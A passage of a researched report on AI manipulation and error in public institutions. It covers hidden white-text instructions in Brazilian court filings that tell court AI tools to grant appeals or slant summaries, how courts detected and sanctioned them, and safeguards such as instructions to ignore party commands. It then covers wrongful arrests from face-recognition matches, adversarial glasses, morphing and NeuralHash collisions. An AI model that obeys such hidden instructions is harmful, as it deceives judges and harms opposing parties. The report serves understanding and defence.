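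The wording gives the lawyers' explanation some support, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. But the text could still have caused harm. If the employer's lawyer had used a chatbot to draft the reply and it had followed the instruction, the employer would have lost arguments without knowing why. The lawyers also could not control who processed the file once they had submitted it, and the court's own software processed the same sentence.

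That software was Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps labour judges and their staff analyse filings and prepare drafts. A regional labour court in the south of Brazil developed it, and the body that supervises the labour courts adopted it nationally, according to A Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. A Tarde and TNOnline report that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious passage, but Sagin says the judge noticed irregularities in the document. Both accounts could be true if the judge examined the file after Galileu raised the alert. *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026), a Folhapress report, gives roughly that sequence. The difference matters for judging how safe these tools are, because the case shows that a court's software can catch the simplest form of concealment only if Galileu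 raised the alert.

The judge fined the two lawyers 10 per cent of the value of the claim, about R$84,250, payable jointly to the federal government. The law allowed up to 20 per cent, but it normally exempts lawyers from this type of fine and leaves their discipline to the bar. According to Sagin, the judge gave two reasons for not applying the exemption. Only a lawyer may draft a petition, so the client could not be responsible for its contents. The exemption also exists to protect lawyers' independence in representing clients, and sabotaging the court is not part of that work. The judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings, because the employer had filed no defence that could have been sabotaged, but he treated the offence as complete once the lawyers had filed the document.

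On 14 May the president of the Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days as a precaution and referred them to the bar's ethics tribunal. According to A Tarde, one of them said she was a former partner of the other, worked only on civil and social security cases and had not had access to the file before the ruling. Both said they would appeal the fine. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026), a round-up of such cases published five months later, mentions the fine and the suspension but gives no result of an appeal.

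### From local courts to the Supreme Court

More cases came to light within weeks. A São Paulo court found a hidden instruction in a petition that a lawyer had filed against a bank in 2025. It was addressed to any AI agent and called for it to grant free legal aid and an urgent order, and to summon the bank. On 19 May 2026 the judge asked the lawyer to explain. His firm replied that many people worked on its filings and that it was investigating where the text had come from, according to Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*. CIJMG had already printed the same instruction, word for word, as an example in its note of 5 May. The instruction was therefore probably circulating among lawyers, perhaps in a template, and some who filed it may not have written it.

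In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, a bank's law firm discovered that the 20 pages of an appeal carried an instruction telling any chatbot asked for a summary to favour the bank's opponent. The judge fined the lawyer responsible R$8,100, Tavares reports. In a similar case in Paraíba, an appeal judge refused in June to suspend fines totalling R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026).

The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, opened a police inquiry and an internal investigation on 20 May after its technicians found hidden instructions in petitions. Its president, Herman Benjamin, said the court's generative AI system, STJ Logos, contained commands that stopped such tricks from working, according to Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026). The court added that its security layers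 had neutralised the attempts.

This assurance is hard to assess from outside. If the "specific commands" are instructions to the model, they reach it as text, just as the attacker's do, and the model may fail to follow either. Two weeks later, the court's technology committee heard a preliminary analysis of how to detect prompt injection, according to the STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026). Since its work on detection was still preliminary, the court may not have known about every attempt, and could vouch only for the ones it had found.

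Lawyers from Brasília had meanwhile told four of the court's judges about 11 criminal cases with signs of hidden commands. The court had already decided all 11, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). These are the most troubling of the reported cases, because they were already decided and a criminal judgment can take away someone's liberty.

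The first case at the Supreme Court (STF) followed in September. A lawyer had used small white type to instruct AI tools to grant an appeal. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer admitted the tactic and said anguish had driven him to it, while Cristiano Zanin, the judge in charge of the case, denied using AI to prepare his votes. The court fined the lawyer two monthly minimum wages.

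Days later another judge of the court, Alexandre de Moraes, fined a lawyer R$5,000. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attack on Brazil's government buildings on 8 January 2023, according to Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*. Estado de Minas reports that Maria Shield, the security module of the court's AI platform, detected an instruction in the header of the lawyer's petition, and that Moraes rejected his claim not to have known about it. The instruction was to refuse commands, which would have made the tool useless for that document, and did not request a favourable ruling. Under the NIST taxonomy, that is closer to an availability attack than an integrity attack.

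The court in the first case punished the lawyer despite Zanin's denial. On 6 August 2026, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a court in Connecticut also imposed sanctions, even though it did not use AI to process filings and so had no software that could have obeyed a hidden instruction. Both courts punished the attempt itself. This approach is simpler to apply than one based on harm, because nobody has to reconstruct what a model did with a document months earlier. However, a list of sanctions cannot be used to estimate how often hidden instructions work, because it counts only the attempts that courts caught.

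### Who pays when counsel hides the text

Clients sometimes bear the penalty for hidden text that they, like the judge, usually cannot see. The table lists some of the cases for which Estado de Minas, Tavares or Sagin reported the consequences.

| Court | Side that filed the text | Who received a penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | Worker | The two lawyers | 10% of the claim |
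| Labour court, São Paulo | Defendant | The two lawyers | Ten minimum wages |
| State court, Ibirité | Bank's opponent | The lawyer | R$8,100 |
| STJ, civil appeal | Municipality | The municipality | 10% of the claim |
| STJ, criminal appeal | Defendant | Nobody yet | Referral to the bar and federal prosecutors |

In the São Paulo labour case, unlike in Parauapebas, the hidden text favoured the party being sued. The defence ended with a hidden request for a judgment dismissing the claim. Either side can use this method, and it costs almost nothing, but a party with more lawyers may be better placed to notice it. The bank in Ibirité had a firm that examined the appeal closely. A worker who could not afford a lawyer and pasted the other side's defence into a public chatbot might never learn that the summary was slanted.

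The STJ fined the municipality in September for litigating in bad faith, because the appeal its attorney signed contained a command hidden in white type. The fine comes out of public money, so residents who had no part in the case pay it. One argument for fining the municipality is that it chooses and supervises its attorneys, and can discipline them or try to recover the money. That argument is weaker when the client is a farm worker or a criminal defendant, who has little means of supervising a lawyer's work.

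On the same day, another panel of the STJ found text in a criminal appeal instructing AI to read the petition in the defence's favour. The panel reported the matter to the bar and to federal prosecutors. Estado de Minas mentions no penalty for the defendant, but he may still suffer for it, because the judges deciding his appeal know that his lawyer tried to deceive them and he may need a new lawyer partway through the case. The worker in Parauapebas, whom the judge expressly spared, faced a similar problem when the bar suspended both lawyers who had signed his petition.

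The intended victim may receive nothing. The Parauapebas fine went to the federal government, not to the employer. Brazilian law provides for compensation when a party litigates in bad faith, Sagin notes, but the injured party must have suffered a loss, and a loss caused by a distorted summary would be hard to prove.

Lawyers can also be wrongly blamed. Estado de Minas warns that internet templates and drafts by other people can carry a command into a lawyer's own petition. Its article promotes a free detection tool, so it has an interest in alarming lawyers, but the identical wording in São Paulo and Minas Gerais makes the warning credible. CIJMG advises judges to ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt before imposing the kind of fine used in Parauapebas. The judge in São Paulo asked for an explanation first. Asking gives a lawyer who inherited the text a chance to say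 so, though the court need not believe it, as the Moraes case shows.

### Searching six million filings

By November, the STJ had scanned nearly 6 million filings and flagged 116, and human reviewers had so far confirmed hidden commands in 40 of those (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*).

About 34 per cent of the flags had therefore proved correct. This is a minimum, because reviewers may not have cleared the other 76. If they do clear them all, about two flags in three will have been false positives, but the scan will still have wrongly flagged only about 0.0013 per cent of filings. It needed to be that selective because hidden commands are so rare, for the reason given in the calculation about fraud lists. A scan that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest filings would have produced about 60,000 flags, far too many to review carefully.

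The confirmed cases amount to about one filing in 150,000. The true rate may be higher, because a detector designed to find white text would miss commands hidden in other ways, and the people most determined to influence a court are likely to hide them more carefully. The forty filings may also come from far fewer than forty lawyers, since a firm can reuse one document many times.

Random checks work well for benefit payments but are not much help with something this rare. If reviewers examined 2,000 unflagged filings, the sample size in the benefit-office example, and found nothing, there could still be about 9,000 hidden commands among the 6 million. To be 95 per cent confident that the scan had missed fewer than 40, they would have to examine about 450,000 filings.

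Planting test documents takes less work. Suppose the court's technicians put 100 filings with hidden commands through the scan and it caught 80. They could then estimate that the 40 confirmed cases were 80% of the real total, which would be about 50, and that the scan had missed about ten. The estimate is reliable only if the planted documents resemble the real ones. If the technicians hide commands only in ways they already know about, they will overestimate how much the scan catches.

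### Whether hidden text has changed a ruling

None of the reports on these cases identifies a ruling that a hidden instruction changed. The STJ says it blocked the attempts it found, the Parauapebas judge found no harm to the proceedings, and Zanin said he did not use AI for his votes. But these statements come from the courts and judges whose work is in question, and nobody has published an account of the 11 criminal cases reported to the STJ that would show whether hidden instructions affected the decisions.

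The outcome of a case is poor evidence of whether hidden text made a difference. The worker in Parauapebas won in part, as his lawyers wanted, but his employer had not contested the claim. To find out, a court would have to run the same model on the same filing several times with the hidden text and several times without it, because language models can give different answers to identical requests. A consistent difference would show that the text had affected the draft, but not that the judge had relied on the draft.

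Three things have to happen before a hidden instruction changes a ruling. The text must reach the model, the model must follow it, and the people who read the output must accept it. In rough terms:

chance of an altered ruling = chance the text gets through × chance the model obeys × chance the reader accepts the result

As a hypothetical example, if 50 per cent of hidden instructions reached the model, the model followed 40 per cent of those, and the reader accepted 10 per cent of the distorted results, then 2 per cent of attempts would change a ruling. If the reader accepted every distorted result, 20 per cent would.

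Experiments mostly measure the middle factor. Computer scientists study language models "as judges", meaning models that grade other models' answers, usually by choosing the better of two. An experimenter adds text to the worse answer and counts how often the model prefers it. Sagin cites research presented at ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, as showing that fairly simple injections can manipulate even the most advanced models, though he adds that newer models increasingly resist the simplest ones.

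These success rates come from benchmark tasks and cannot be applied to courts. An experimenter can try many versions of an attack and see the result of each, whereas a lawyer files one document and sees only the ruling, months later, without learning what the software did. A grading model must pick a winner, so a successful attack immediately produces the wrong one, but a court's summary goes to a person who may know the case. On the other hand, benchmark answers are typically short, and a person may find it harder to spot an instruction buried in hundreds of pages of exhibits. To measure the success rate for its own system, a court would have to test it on filings like those it receives.

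### The safeguards of June 2026

The CNJ approved its technical note on 9 June 2026, four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling. The note proposes measures to the courts and leaves penalties to individual judges. It distinguishes injections that make a system reveal secret information, such as a password or a sealed document, from those that change what the system does, for example by making it leave an argument out of a summary.

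A simple output filter works fairly well against the first kind, because the court can list in advance what must never appear. The CNJ also suggests blocking phrases that belong in a judgment, such as an order granting a request, from the output of a tool that is only supposed to summarise. A filter is much weaker against the second kind, because a summary can reflect a hidden instruction while looking impartial and containing no suspicious words.

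For that reason the CNJ wants protection to begin before the model reads anything. Its preferred design has a separate program that prepares each document:

1. The program extracts the text and keeps a record of its colour, size, contrast and position on the page.
2. It separates the words an ordinary reader would see from anything hidden or abnormal, and sends the model mainly the visible text.
3. It stores the suspicious passage with its page number and the reason for setting it aside, so that a person can examine it.
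4. The court then certifies in the case file what the system found, in which document, and what it did about it.

Keeping the colour and position of text would change current practice. According to Sagin, the CNJ's national store held about 3.6 billion case documents in 2023, all converted to plain text. The conversion makes hidden words readable but discards the formatting that would show they had been hidden. An investigator searching the store could find a sentence addressed to AI and not know whether it had been visible on the page.

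CIJMG suggests automatic filters that remove hidden text. The CNJ objects to silent removal, because the text may be evidence of misconduct and the parties should know about it. If the court's tool deletes an instruction without telling anyone, the opposing party never learns that the same instruction may have affected their own lawyer's chatbot.

CIJMG also offers judges an instruction to put before their requests. It tells the model to ignore commands from the parties, report any it finds, and draft a passage condemning the party responsible, with the maximum legal fine. This is hard to reconcile with CIJMG's own advice to ask the party first. If the model mistook an ordinary request for an injection, it would draft an accusation against someone who had done nothing wrong.

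The CNJ recommends fixed formats for the output. A summary would have set fields for the main facts, requests, legal grounds, disputed points and any uncertainties, preferably with the page that supports each statement. The CNJ also wants courts to log the document, the model version, its instructions and its answer, which would let them rerun a suspicious case. It warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security, and recommends varied, periodic tests that adapt to the system's defences. It would phase in these measures, starting with the most exposed systems, because courts told to do everything at once might comply only on paper.

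The last safeguard is human review, which Brazilian rules already require for AI output in the courts. Sagin says that review, along with logs and training, is the main protection for the system used in Mato Grosso. CIJMG writes that a critical reading by the judge's staff neutralises injections that get past the filters. The CNJ considers human review central but insufficient. It warns that review can become "merely formal" without logs, sources and markings of suspicious passages, especially in courts with a heavy caseload, or when reviewers have no training.

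The CNJ's caution seems better founded. A clerk will notice that a summary omits the best argument in a 40-page appeal only if they have read the appeal. If they have read only the summary, their confirmation is not a second check. Page references help the clerk catch false statements, but they help much less with omissions, because an argument missing from the summary has no page reference. To find it, the clerk has to go back to the filing, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

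## Police face recognition: false matches and chosen inputs

Face recognition software can give a detective the name of a possible match for a picture of an unknown thief. Unlike a clerk, who can check a doubtful summary against the original filing, the detective has no such document and must find other evidence that the named person was at the scene. In several American cases, innocent people went to jail after detectives found little or no such evidence. Most of these cases involved no attack, but in one the police had searched a photograph from a forged identity card, so a criminal had chosen the software's input.

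### How a face search works

Face-recognition software finds the face in a photograph, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, a list of numbers, often 512 long. Engineers train the network on many photographs of each person until pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

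If every vector has length 1, the software can measure similarity by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose that vectors had only three entries, and that the thief's picture gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). A driver whose licence photograph gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores

(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) + (0 × 0) = 0.96

while a driver with (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48. Identical vectors score 1.

A police search compares a face with every photograph in a gallery, such as a state's mugshots or driving licence photos, and returns the most similar ones, whereas an identity check compares a face only with that of the person the user claims to be. Some police systems list everyone whose similarity score is above a threshold. Others list a fixed number of the highest scorers, so they produce names even when the person police are looking for is not in the gallery.

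The size of the gallery matters a great deal. Suppose the threshold is strict enough that two photographs of different people match only once in a million comparisons. A search of 10 million photographs would then return, on average,

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false candidates

and the chance of getting at least one is above 99.99 per cent. With 100,000 photographs, the expected number is 0.1. If the thief is in the larger gallery and also scores above the threshold, the list has about 11 names, one of them right. If not, everyone on it is innocent.

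A higher threshold removes false candidates but misses more guilty people, especially when the picture is grainy. The calculation also treats all strangers as equally likely to match, but relatives and people of the same sex, age and ethnic origin match more often. A larger gallery makes a mistake harder for a person to see, because the closest of 10 million strangers will usually look more like the thief than the closest of 100,000.

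### The photograph on the forged card

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and forged documents to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports on the complaint that Angela Lipps later filed. According to the complaint, an investigator in West Fargo, a separate city with its own police, used face-recognition software to search for the face on one of the forged cards. The software returned a photograph of Lipps from social media. She lived in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, and says she had never been to North Dakota.

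Sottile (2026) reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that West Fargo police used Clearview AI, whose gallery holds billions of photographs scraped from the internet. At the false-match rate in the example above, each billion photographs would add 1,000 false candidates, so a search on this scale needs a far stricter threshold.

Nobody has publicly established whose face was on the card. If it was the thief's, the software wrongly matched two women who look alike. If it was a picture of Lipps that the forger had copied from the internet, the software matched the right person, and the mistake was to infer that the card showed the woman carrying it. The card could also have shown a third person or an altered image.

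West Fargo police said the software had found a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps", which suggests a resemblance. But Lipps alleges that the woman in the banks' surveillance footage differs from her in face, build and tattoos. If so, the fake ID may not have shown the thief. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, acknowledged that possibility when he said that a person using a fake ID is not necessarily the person in its photograph.

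The difference affects what would prevent a repeat. A more accurate matcher might have told two similar women apart, but if the card carried a stolen picture of Lipps, it would have matched the picture to her with even more confidence. Either way, the forger presumably chose the picture to satisfy a bank teller. Nothing in the public record suggests that she had police software in mind, so the case is not a proven adversarial attack.

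Fargo's detectives did not know that West Fargo had searched only the card. They assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs and, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), had sent them to the state-run system. They also assumed that the card was the one the thief had used in a Fargo incident on 9 May, Zibolski said in WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. The charging documents therefore described the software as having identified Lipps in the surveillance videos, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Zibolski said he discovered the error only in March 2026, three months after her release. His department then sent the surveillance photographs to the state's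 intelligence centre, which returned other potential suspects.

Police in Fargo and West Fargo had the same match from the same model, but only Fargo's investigation led to an arrest. West Fargo's police charged nobody. They told MPR News that they did not have enough evidence to charge any person of interest in their own case, and that they had passed on the connection to Lipps at Fargo's request. According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, Lipps alleges that a West Fargo investigator considered her a suspect and declined to seek a warrant.

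### What Lipps alleges and what is established

Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota. The match may not account for all of that time, because Gulf News reports, citing court records, that part of the Tennessee detention was for probation violations in an unrelated matter.

Her lawyer eventually produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. These could have helped her much earlier, but she had no one to show them to. According to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), prosecutors learned on 30 October that she was in the county jail and told the detective on 5 December. He interviewed her two weeks later. She left jail on 24 December.

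In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* summarises the answer the defendants filed in November. The table compares the two sides' positions with other evidence on the public record.

| Lipps's allegation | Position of the city and Heck | Other evidence |
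|---|---|---|
| Heck presented the match as a positive identification | They deny it | The charging documents described her as identified in the videos |
| Heck did not corroborate the match | They deny it, and say investigators also used other methods | The former chief said investigators had overlooked steps |
| The city lacked proper policies and training | They admit having no written policy and no in-house training, but deny inadequate supervision | The police have since adopted a formal policy |
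| She had no part in the frauds | In December 2025 the police called her involvement "not definitive" | Her bank records led prosecutors to drop the charges |

For one of the other methods, the detective compared the surveillance video by eye with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Zibolski had earlier defended the case by saying that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause. But if the documents they read described a search of the surveillance video that never took place, both approvals would have rested on the detectives' mistaken assumption, which the prosecutor and judge could not have caught by reading carefully.

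The dismissal left prosecutors free to refile the charges. One of her lawyers told Ratanpal that the authorities had never formally withdrawn their suspicion of her (*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). By early December 2026, the city had asked the federal court to dismiss her suit permanently, according to *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (Electric 94.9, 2026).

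### Three arrests without an attacker

No one alleges an adversarial attack in the cases of Robert Dillon, Jalil Richardson or Alain Vizcay Osorio. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An investigator searched grainy surveillance footage with FACES, a system run by a Florida sheriff's office. Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, appeared on its list of possible matches. Police arrested him in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and pledged his truck to raise bail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

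Dillon sued in June 2026. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes his complaint, which accuses the lead officer of treating the list as a near-certain identification and omitting evidence in Dillon's favour from the warrant application. The officer also allegedly failed to consider that the suspect was reportedly a regular customer of the restaurant, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lived 300 miles away.

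In 2025, a man reported that he had bought a stolen car in a Jacksonville parking lot, and investigators searched the surveillance footage. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, face recognition software flagged Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an "85 percent match". That figure is a similarity score, not the probability that he was the seller, which also depends on how many other people in the gallery score as high and on whether the seller is in it. Richardson spent 86 days in custody. Time cards showed that he had been at work during the sale.

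A large gallery brings in people like these, whom no detective would otherwise have considered. A suspect named in a local tip usually has some connection with the place or the victim, but one found by searching a whole state or the internet may have none. Investigators should therefore be more doubtful when there is no connection.

A federal judge has ruled in Osorio's case on how far a match can justify an arrest. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing.

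On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he held the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused at this stage to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The judge saw good reason to believe no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name.

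The ruling lets the case continue but does not find that Kilmer acted as Osorio alleges. It does not bind the court in North Dakota, and Fargo's lawyers can argue that their case is different because the detective personally compared the photographs. The dispute there may therefore depend on what counts as corroboration.

Courts can examine a face recognition search only if officers disclose it. In a Louisiana case, Randal Reid spent nearly a week in jail over stolen purses. According to Reid's lawsuit, as described by Fortune (2023), the detective's affidavit did not mention face recognition and attributed the identification to a "credible source".

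### Why the witness agrees with the software

The Jacksonville sheriff's office rejected the description of Richardson's arrest as an AI error because the victim had picked him out of a photo line-up. That would be independent evidence in an ordinary line-up, where the police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to his face, put his photograph among those of people known to be innocent, and see whether the witness chooses him.

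When police find a candidate through a face search, the software has already picked him out of millions of people for his resemblance to the offender, so even an innocent candidate will look like the person the witness remembers. Officers then choose the other photographs for their resemblance to the candidate, not to the offender, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) points out in Dillon's lawsuit. The candidate may therefore be the only person in the line-up chosen for looking like the offender, and an honest and careful witness can pick him for that reason.

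A witness's identification is much weaker evidence when innocent suspects closely resemble the thief, as invented figures can show. Suppose a detective takes one name from the list of 11 in the earlier example, so the odds that he has the thief are 1 to 10. Witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/5, or 12, and raises the chance of guilt from 9 to 55 per cent. But if an innocent suspect would be a close double whom witnesses pick 45 per cent of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by only 60/45, and the chance of guilt rises to just 12 per cent.

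After a face recognition match in a carjacking investigation, Detroit police put Porcha Woodruff's photograph in a line-up, then arrested her in front of her children while she was pregnant. Prosecutors dismissed the case for insufficient evidence, according to Fortune (2023). The ACLU, which represented Robert Williams in another Detroit case, argues in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that neither the match nor the line-up that followed was reliable.

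Lawyers on the same side disagree about the remedy. Eric Rice, who represents Lipps, said in A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that Fargo police should have shown eyewitnesses her photograph alongside photographs of non-suspects. Nate Freed Wessler of the ACLU considers the technology dangerous even with that safeguard, and wants police to check alibis, phone locations, fingerprints and DNA. Wessler's argument is stronger, because a line-up offers little protection to someone who closely resembles the culprit. It might have cleared Lipps if she really looks nothing like the woman in the footage, but a witness could mistake a close double for that woman, and so could a detective comparing photographs by eye.

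### Leads, solved cases and the count of wrongful arrests

Police forces and suppliers generally describe a match as a lead. Clearview told A&E that its product does not make identifications or recommend arrests. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw a detective out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause. The rule that a match is only a lead worked in West Fargo, for example, where police charged nobody and still use Clearview.

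Such leads do help solve crimes. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in *How Facial Recognition Makes You Safer* (2019) that detectives requested 7,024 searches in 2018. Analysts returned possible matches in 1,851 cases, and 998 arrests followed. The searches produce suspects, but not every arrest leads to a conviction, and O'Neill did not say how many of these arrests were mistaken.

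The risk also depends on what police use a face search for. In 2018 a gunman killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland. Officers caught him at the scene, and when he would not identify himself, they used a face search to learn his name. They already knew they had the right man. A false match could have sent officers to the wrong house, but no one would have become a murder suspect because of the match alone.

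Reason and Common Dreams report that by June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people arrested in the United States since 2019 because of false face matches. Wessler gave a figure of 14 in an A&E article first published a month earlier. He thinks the true number is much higher because police often do not tell defence lawyers or judges that they used the technology. People who plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail are also unlikely to appear in the count. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these 15 cases without knowing how many searches police run and how many of them lead to arrests.

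Some face searches happen outside any police force's procedures. ACLU of Georgia describes a bank investigator who sent a suspect's picture to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of a woman in Oklahoma, who had been at home with her family when the frauds took place in Maryland. As in Fargo, the people who received the name had not run the search.

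### Impersonation on purpose

The clearest experiment in deliberate impersonation is *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), which tested whether a person could fool face recognition by wearing something in front of a camera. The researchers had full access to the networks they attacked. Their software adjusted the colours of a pair of spectacle frames until the network identified the wearer as a chosen target. It used several photographs of the wearer so that the pattern would still work if the wearer's pose changed slightly, and it favoured smooth patterns and colours that a printer could reproduce. The researchers printed the frames on glossy paper and attached them to real glasses.

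Three people tried to impersonate assigned targets on two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In four of the six attempts, the network identified them as the target in between 88 and 100 per cent of the photographs, and in the other two, in about 16 per cent. One of the male researchers passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88 per cent of his pictures. When the researchers counted only identifications above a confidence threshold, his rate fell to 48 per cent, and the two weakest attempts failed completely.

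These rates do not carry over to a police search. The networks chose from a short list, whereas a person trying to frame someone in a gallery of 10 million would have to look more like the victim than like almost anyone else in it. The experiment also used cooperative subjects photographed indoors, and the attackers could inspect the networks. Someone attacking a commercial police system would probably have to practise on a substitute system and rely on the attack also working on the real one.

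Face morphing requires less knowledge of the software. The attacker blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. Suppose two strangers' faces have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose similarity is 0. The vector halfway between them, scaled to length 1, is about (0.71, 0.71) and has a similarity of about 0.71 to each. With a threshold of 0.6, the two strangers would not match each other, but the blend would match both. Real morphs do not land exactly halfway, but the principle is the same.

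In *The Magic Passport* (2014), Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni tested morphs, which are photographs that blend faces, on two commercial matchers and found that one photograph could pass as more than one person. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! said it had obtained a genuine passport with a photograph that blended one member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. People make most morphs to let two people share a document, not to incriminate either one. But if a thief put a blend of her own face and a stranger's on a forged card, the photograph could look enough like her to satisfy a teller and still lead a face search to the stranger.

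According to guidelines that NIST published in August 2025, the best software for detecting morphs from a single photograph can catch nearly all those made with a program it was trained on, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine photographs. With morphs from an unfamiliar program, the detection rate can fall well below 40 per cent. Detectors that also use a second, trustworthy photograph of the person were able to catch between 72 and 90 per cent of morphs. Police investigating an unknown thief do not have that second photograph, so they would have to use the less dependable single-photograph method on a card like the one in West Fargo.

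An attacker can also make an innocent file match a forbidden one, as programmers showed with an Apple system in 2021. That August, Apple announced that it would check photographs bound for its cloud storage against known images of child sexual abuse. Its NeuralHash program used a neural network to reduce each picture to a 96-bit code that stayed the same after small edits. Within two weeks a programmer had extracted a version of the network from Apple's devices, and within hours another had produced a meaningless grey picture with the same code as a photograph of a dog. Anish Athalye, who had earlier helped to break the defences based on obfuscated gradients, then released a tool that altered an ordinary picture until it had a chosen code. To incriminate someone, an attacker would also have needed the code of a forbidden image and a way to put about 30 altered pictures, Apple's threshold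 for acting, in the victim's account. Apple said its final system would use a different version of NeuralHash, a second matching program and human reviewers. It abandoned the plan in 2022, so these false matches never led to an accusation.

No public report identifies anyone whom an attacker has framed by fooling police face recognition. The Lipps case comes closest, because a criminal chose the picture. It also shows that an attacker might not need any machine learning to frame someone. A forger could put a stranger's photograph on a card and leave it for the police to find, and an accurate search could then lead them to the stranger.

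Such a case would be hard to recognise, because even the detective might not know where the searched image came from. A defence lawyer would need the image, its source and the full list of candidates to identify one. In Lipps's case, comparing the card with the photographs she had posted online could show whether the forger had copied one.

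## Face and voice checks for benefits and tax

Benefit offices and tax authorities usually use face or voice recognition to check that people are who they say they are, whereas police searches use a face to find an unknown person's name. Mistakes in benefit and tax checks seldom lead to an arrest, but they can let a thief collect money in someone else's name or cut off a person who lives on that money.

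### One threshold, two errors

One-to-one verification compares a new sample, such as a selfie, with a single stored one, such as the photograph on a driving licence. The software scores their similarity and accepts the claimant if the score is above the threshold. Because it makes only one comparison, it avoids the problem that large galleries cause in police searches.

The system can accept an impostor (a false match) or reject the right person (a false non-match). Two pictures of the same woman never score as identical, because the light, the camera and her age differ. Some pairs of her pictures will score no higher than a picture of her paired with one of a stranger who resembles her. Raising the threshold, the score needed to pass, turns away more impostors and more of the right people, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both errors at once, an agency needs better software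 or better pictures.

Suppose 10 million honest people claim benefits, and an agency worried about fraud tightens its check. If the share of honest claimants it wrongly rejects rises from 1 to 3 per cent, it locks out 300,000 of them instead of 100,000. One Australian government agency used the national Face Verification Service 2,492,804 times in 2024–25, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2024–25*. If nearly all those checks involved honest people, each percentage-point rise in wrongful rejections would add about 25,000 failed checks a year.

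The agency's gain from a stricter threshold depends on how impostors behave. If the scores of matching and non-matching pairs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the old threshold let through one stranger in 10,000, the stricter threshold would let through about one in 64,000. If 100,000 thieves each showed the camera their own face under a stolen name, the old threshold would admit ten of them and the stricter one would admit one or two, so the change would stop eight or nine more thieves and lock out 200,000 more honest people.

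Tightening the match threshold is even less useful against a thief who presents a photograph of the victim or a copy of the victim's voice, because a good copy resembles the victim closely enough to score highly. Agencies therefore add a separate test of whether the sample comes from a live person. That test has its own threshold, and it too can accept an impostor or reject the real person.

Many systems let people who fail a check try again. This helps an honest claimant who stood in bad light, but it may not help someone whose licence photograph is ten years old, and it also gives a thief another chance to pass.

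### False invoices in Shanghai

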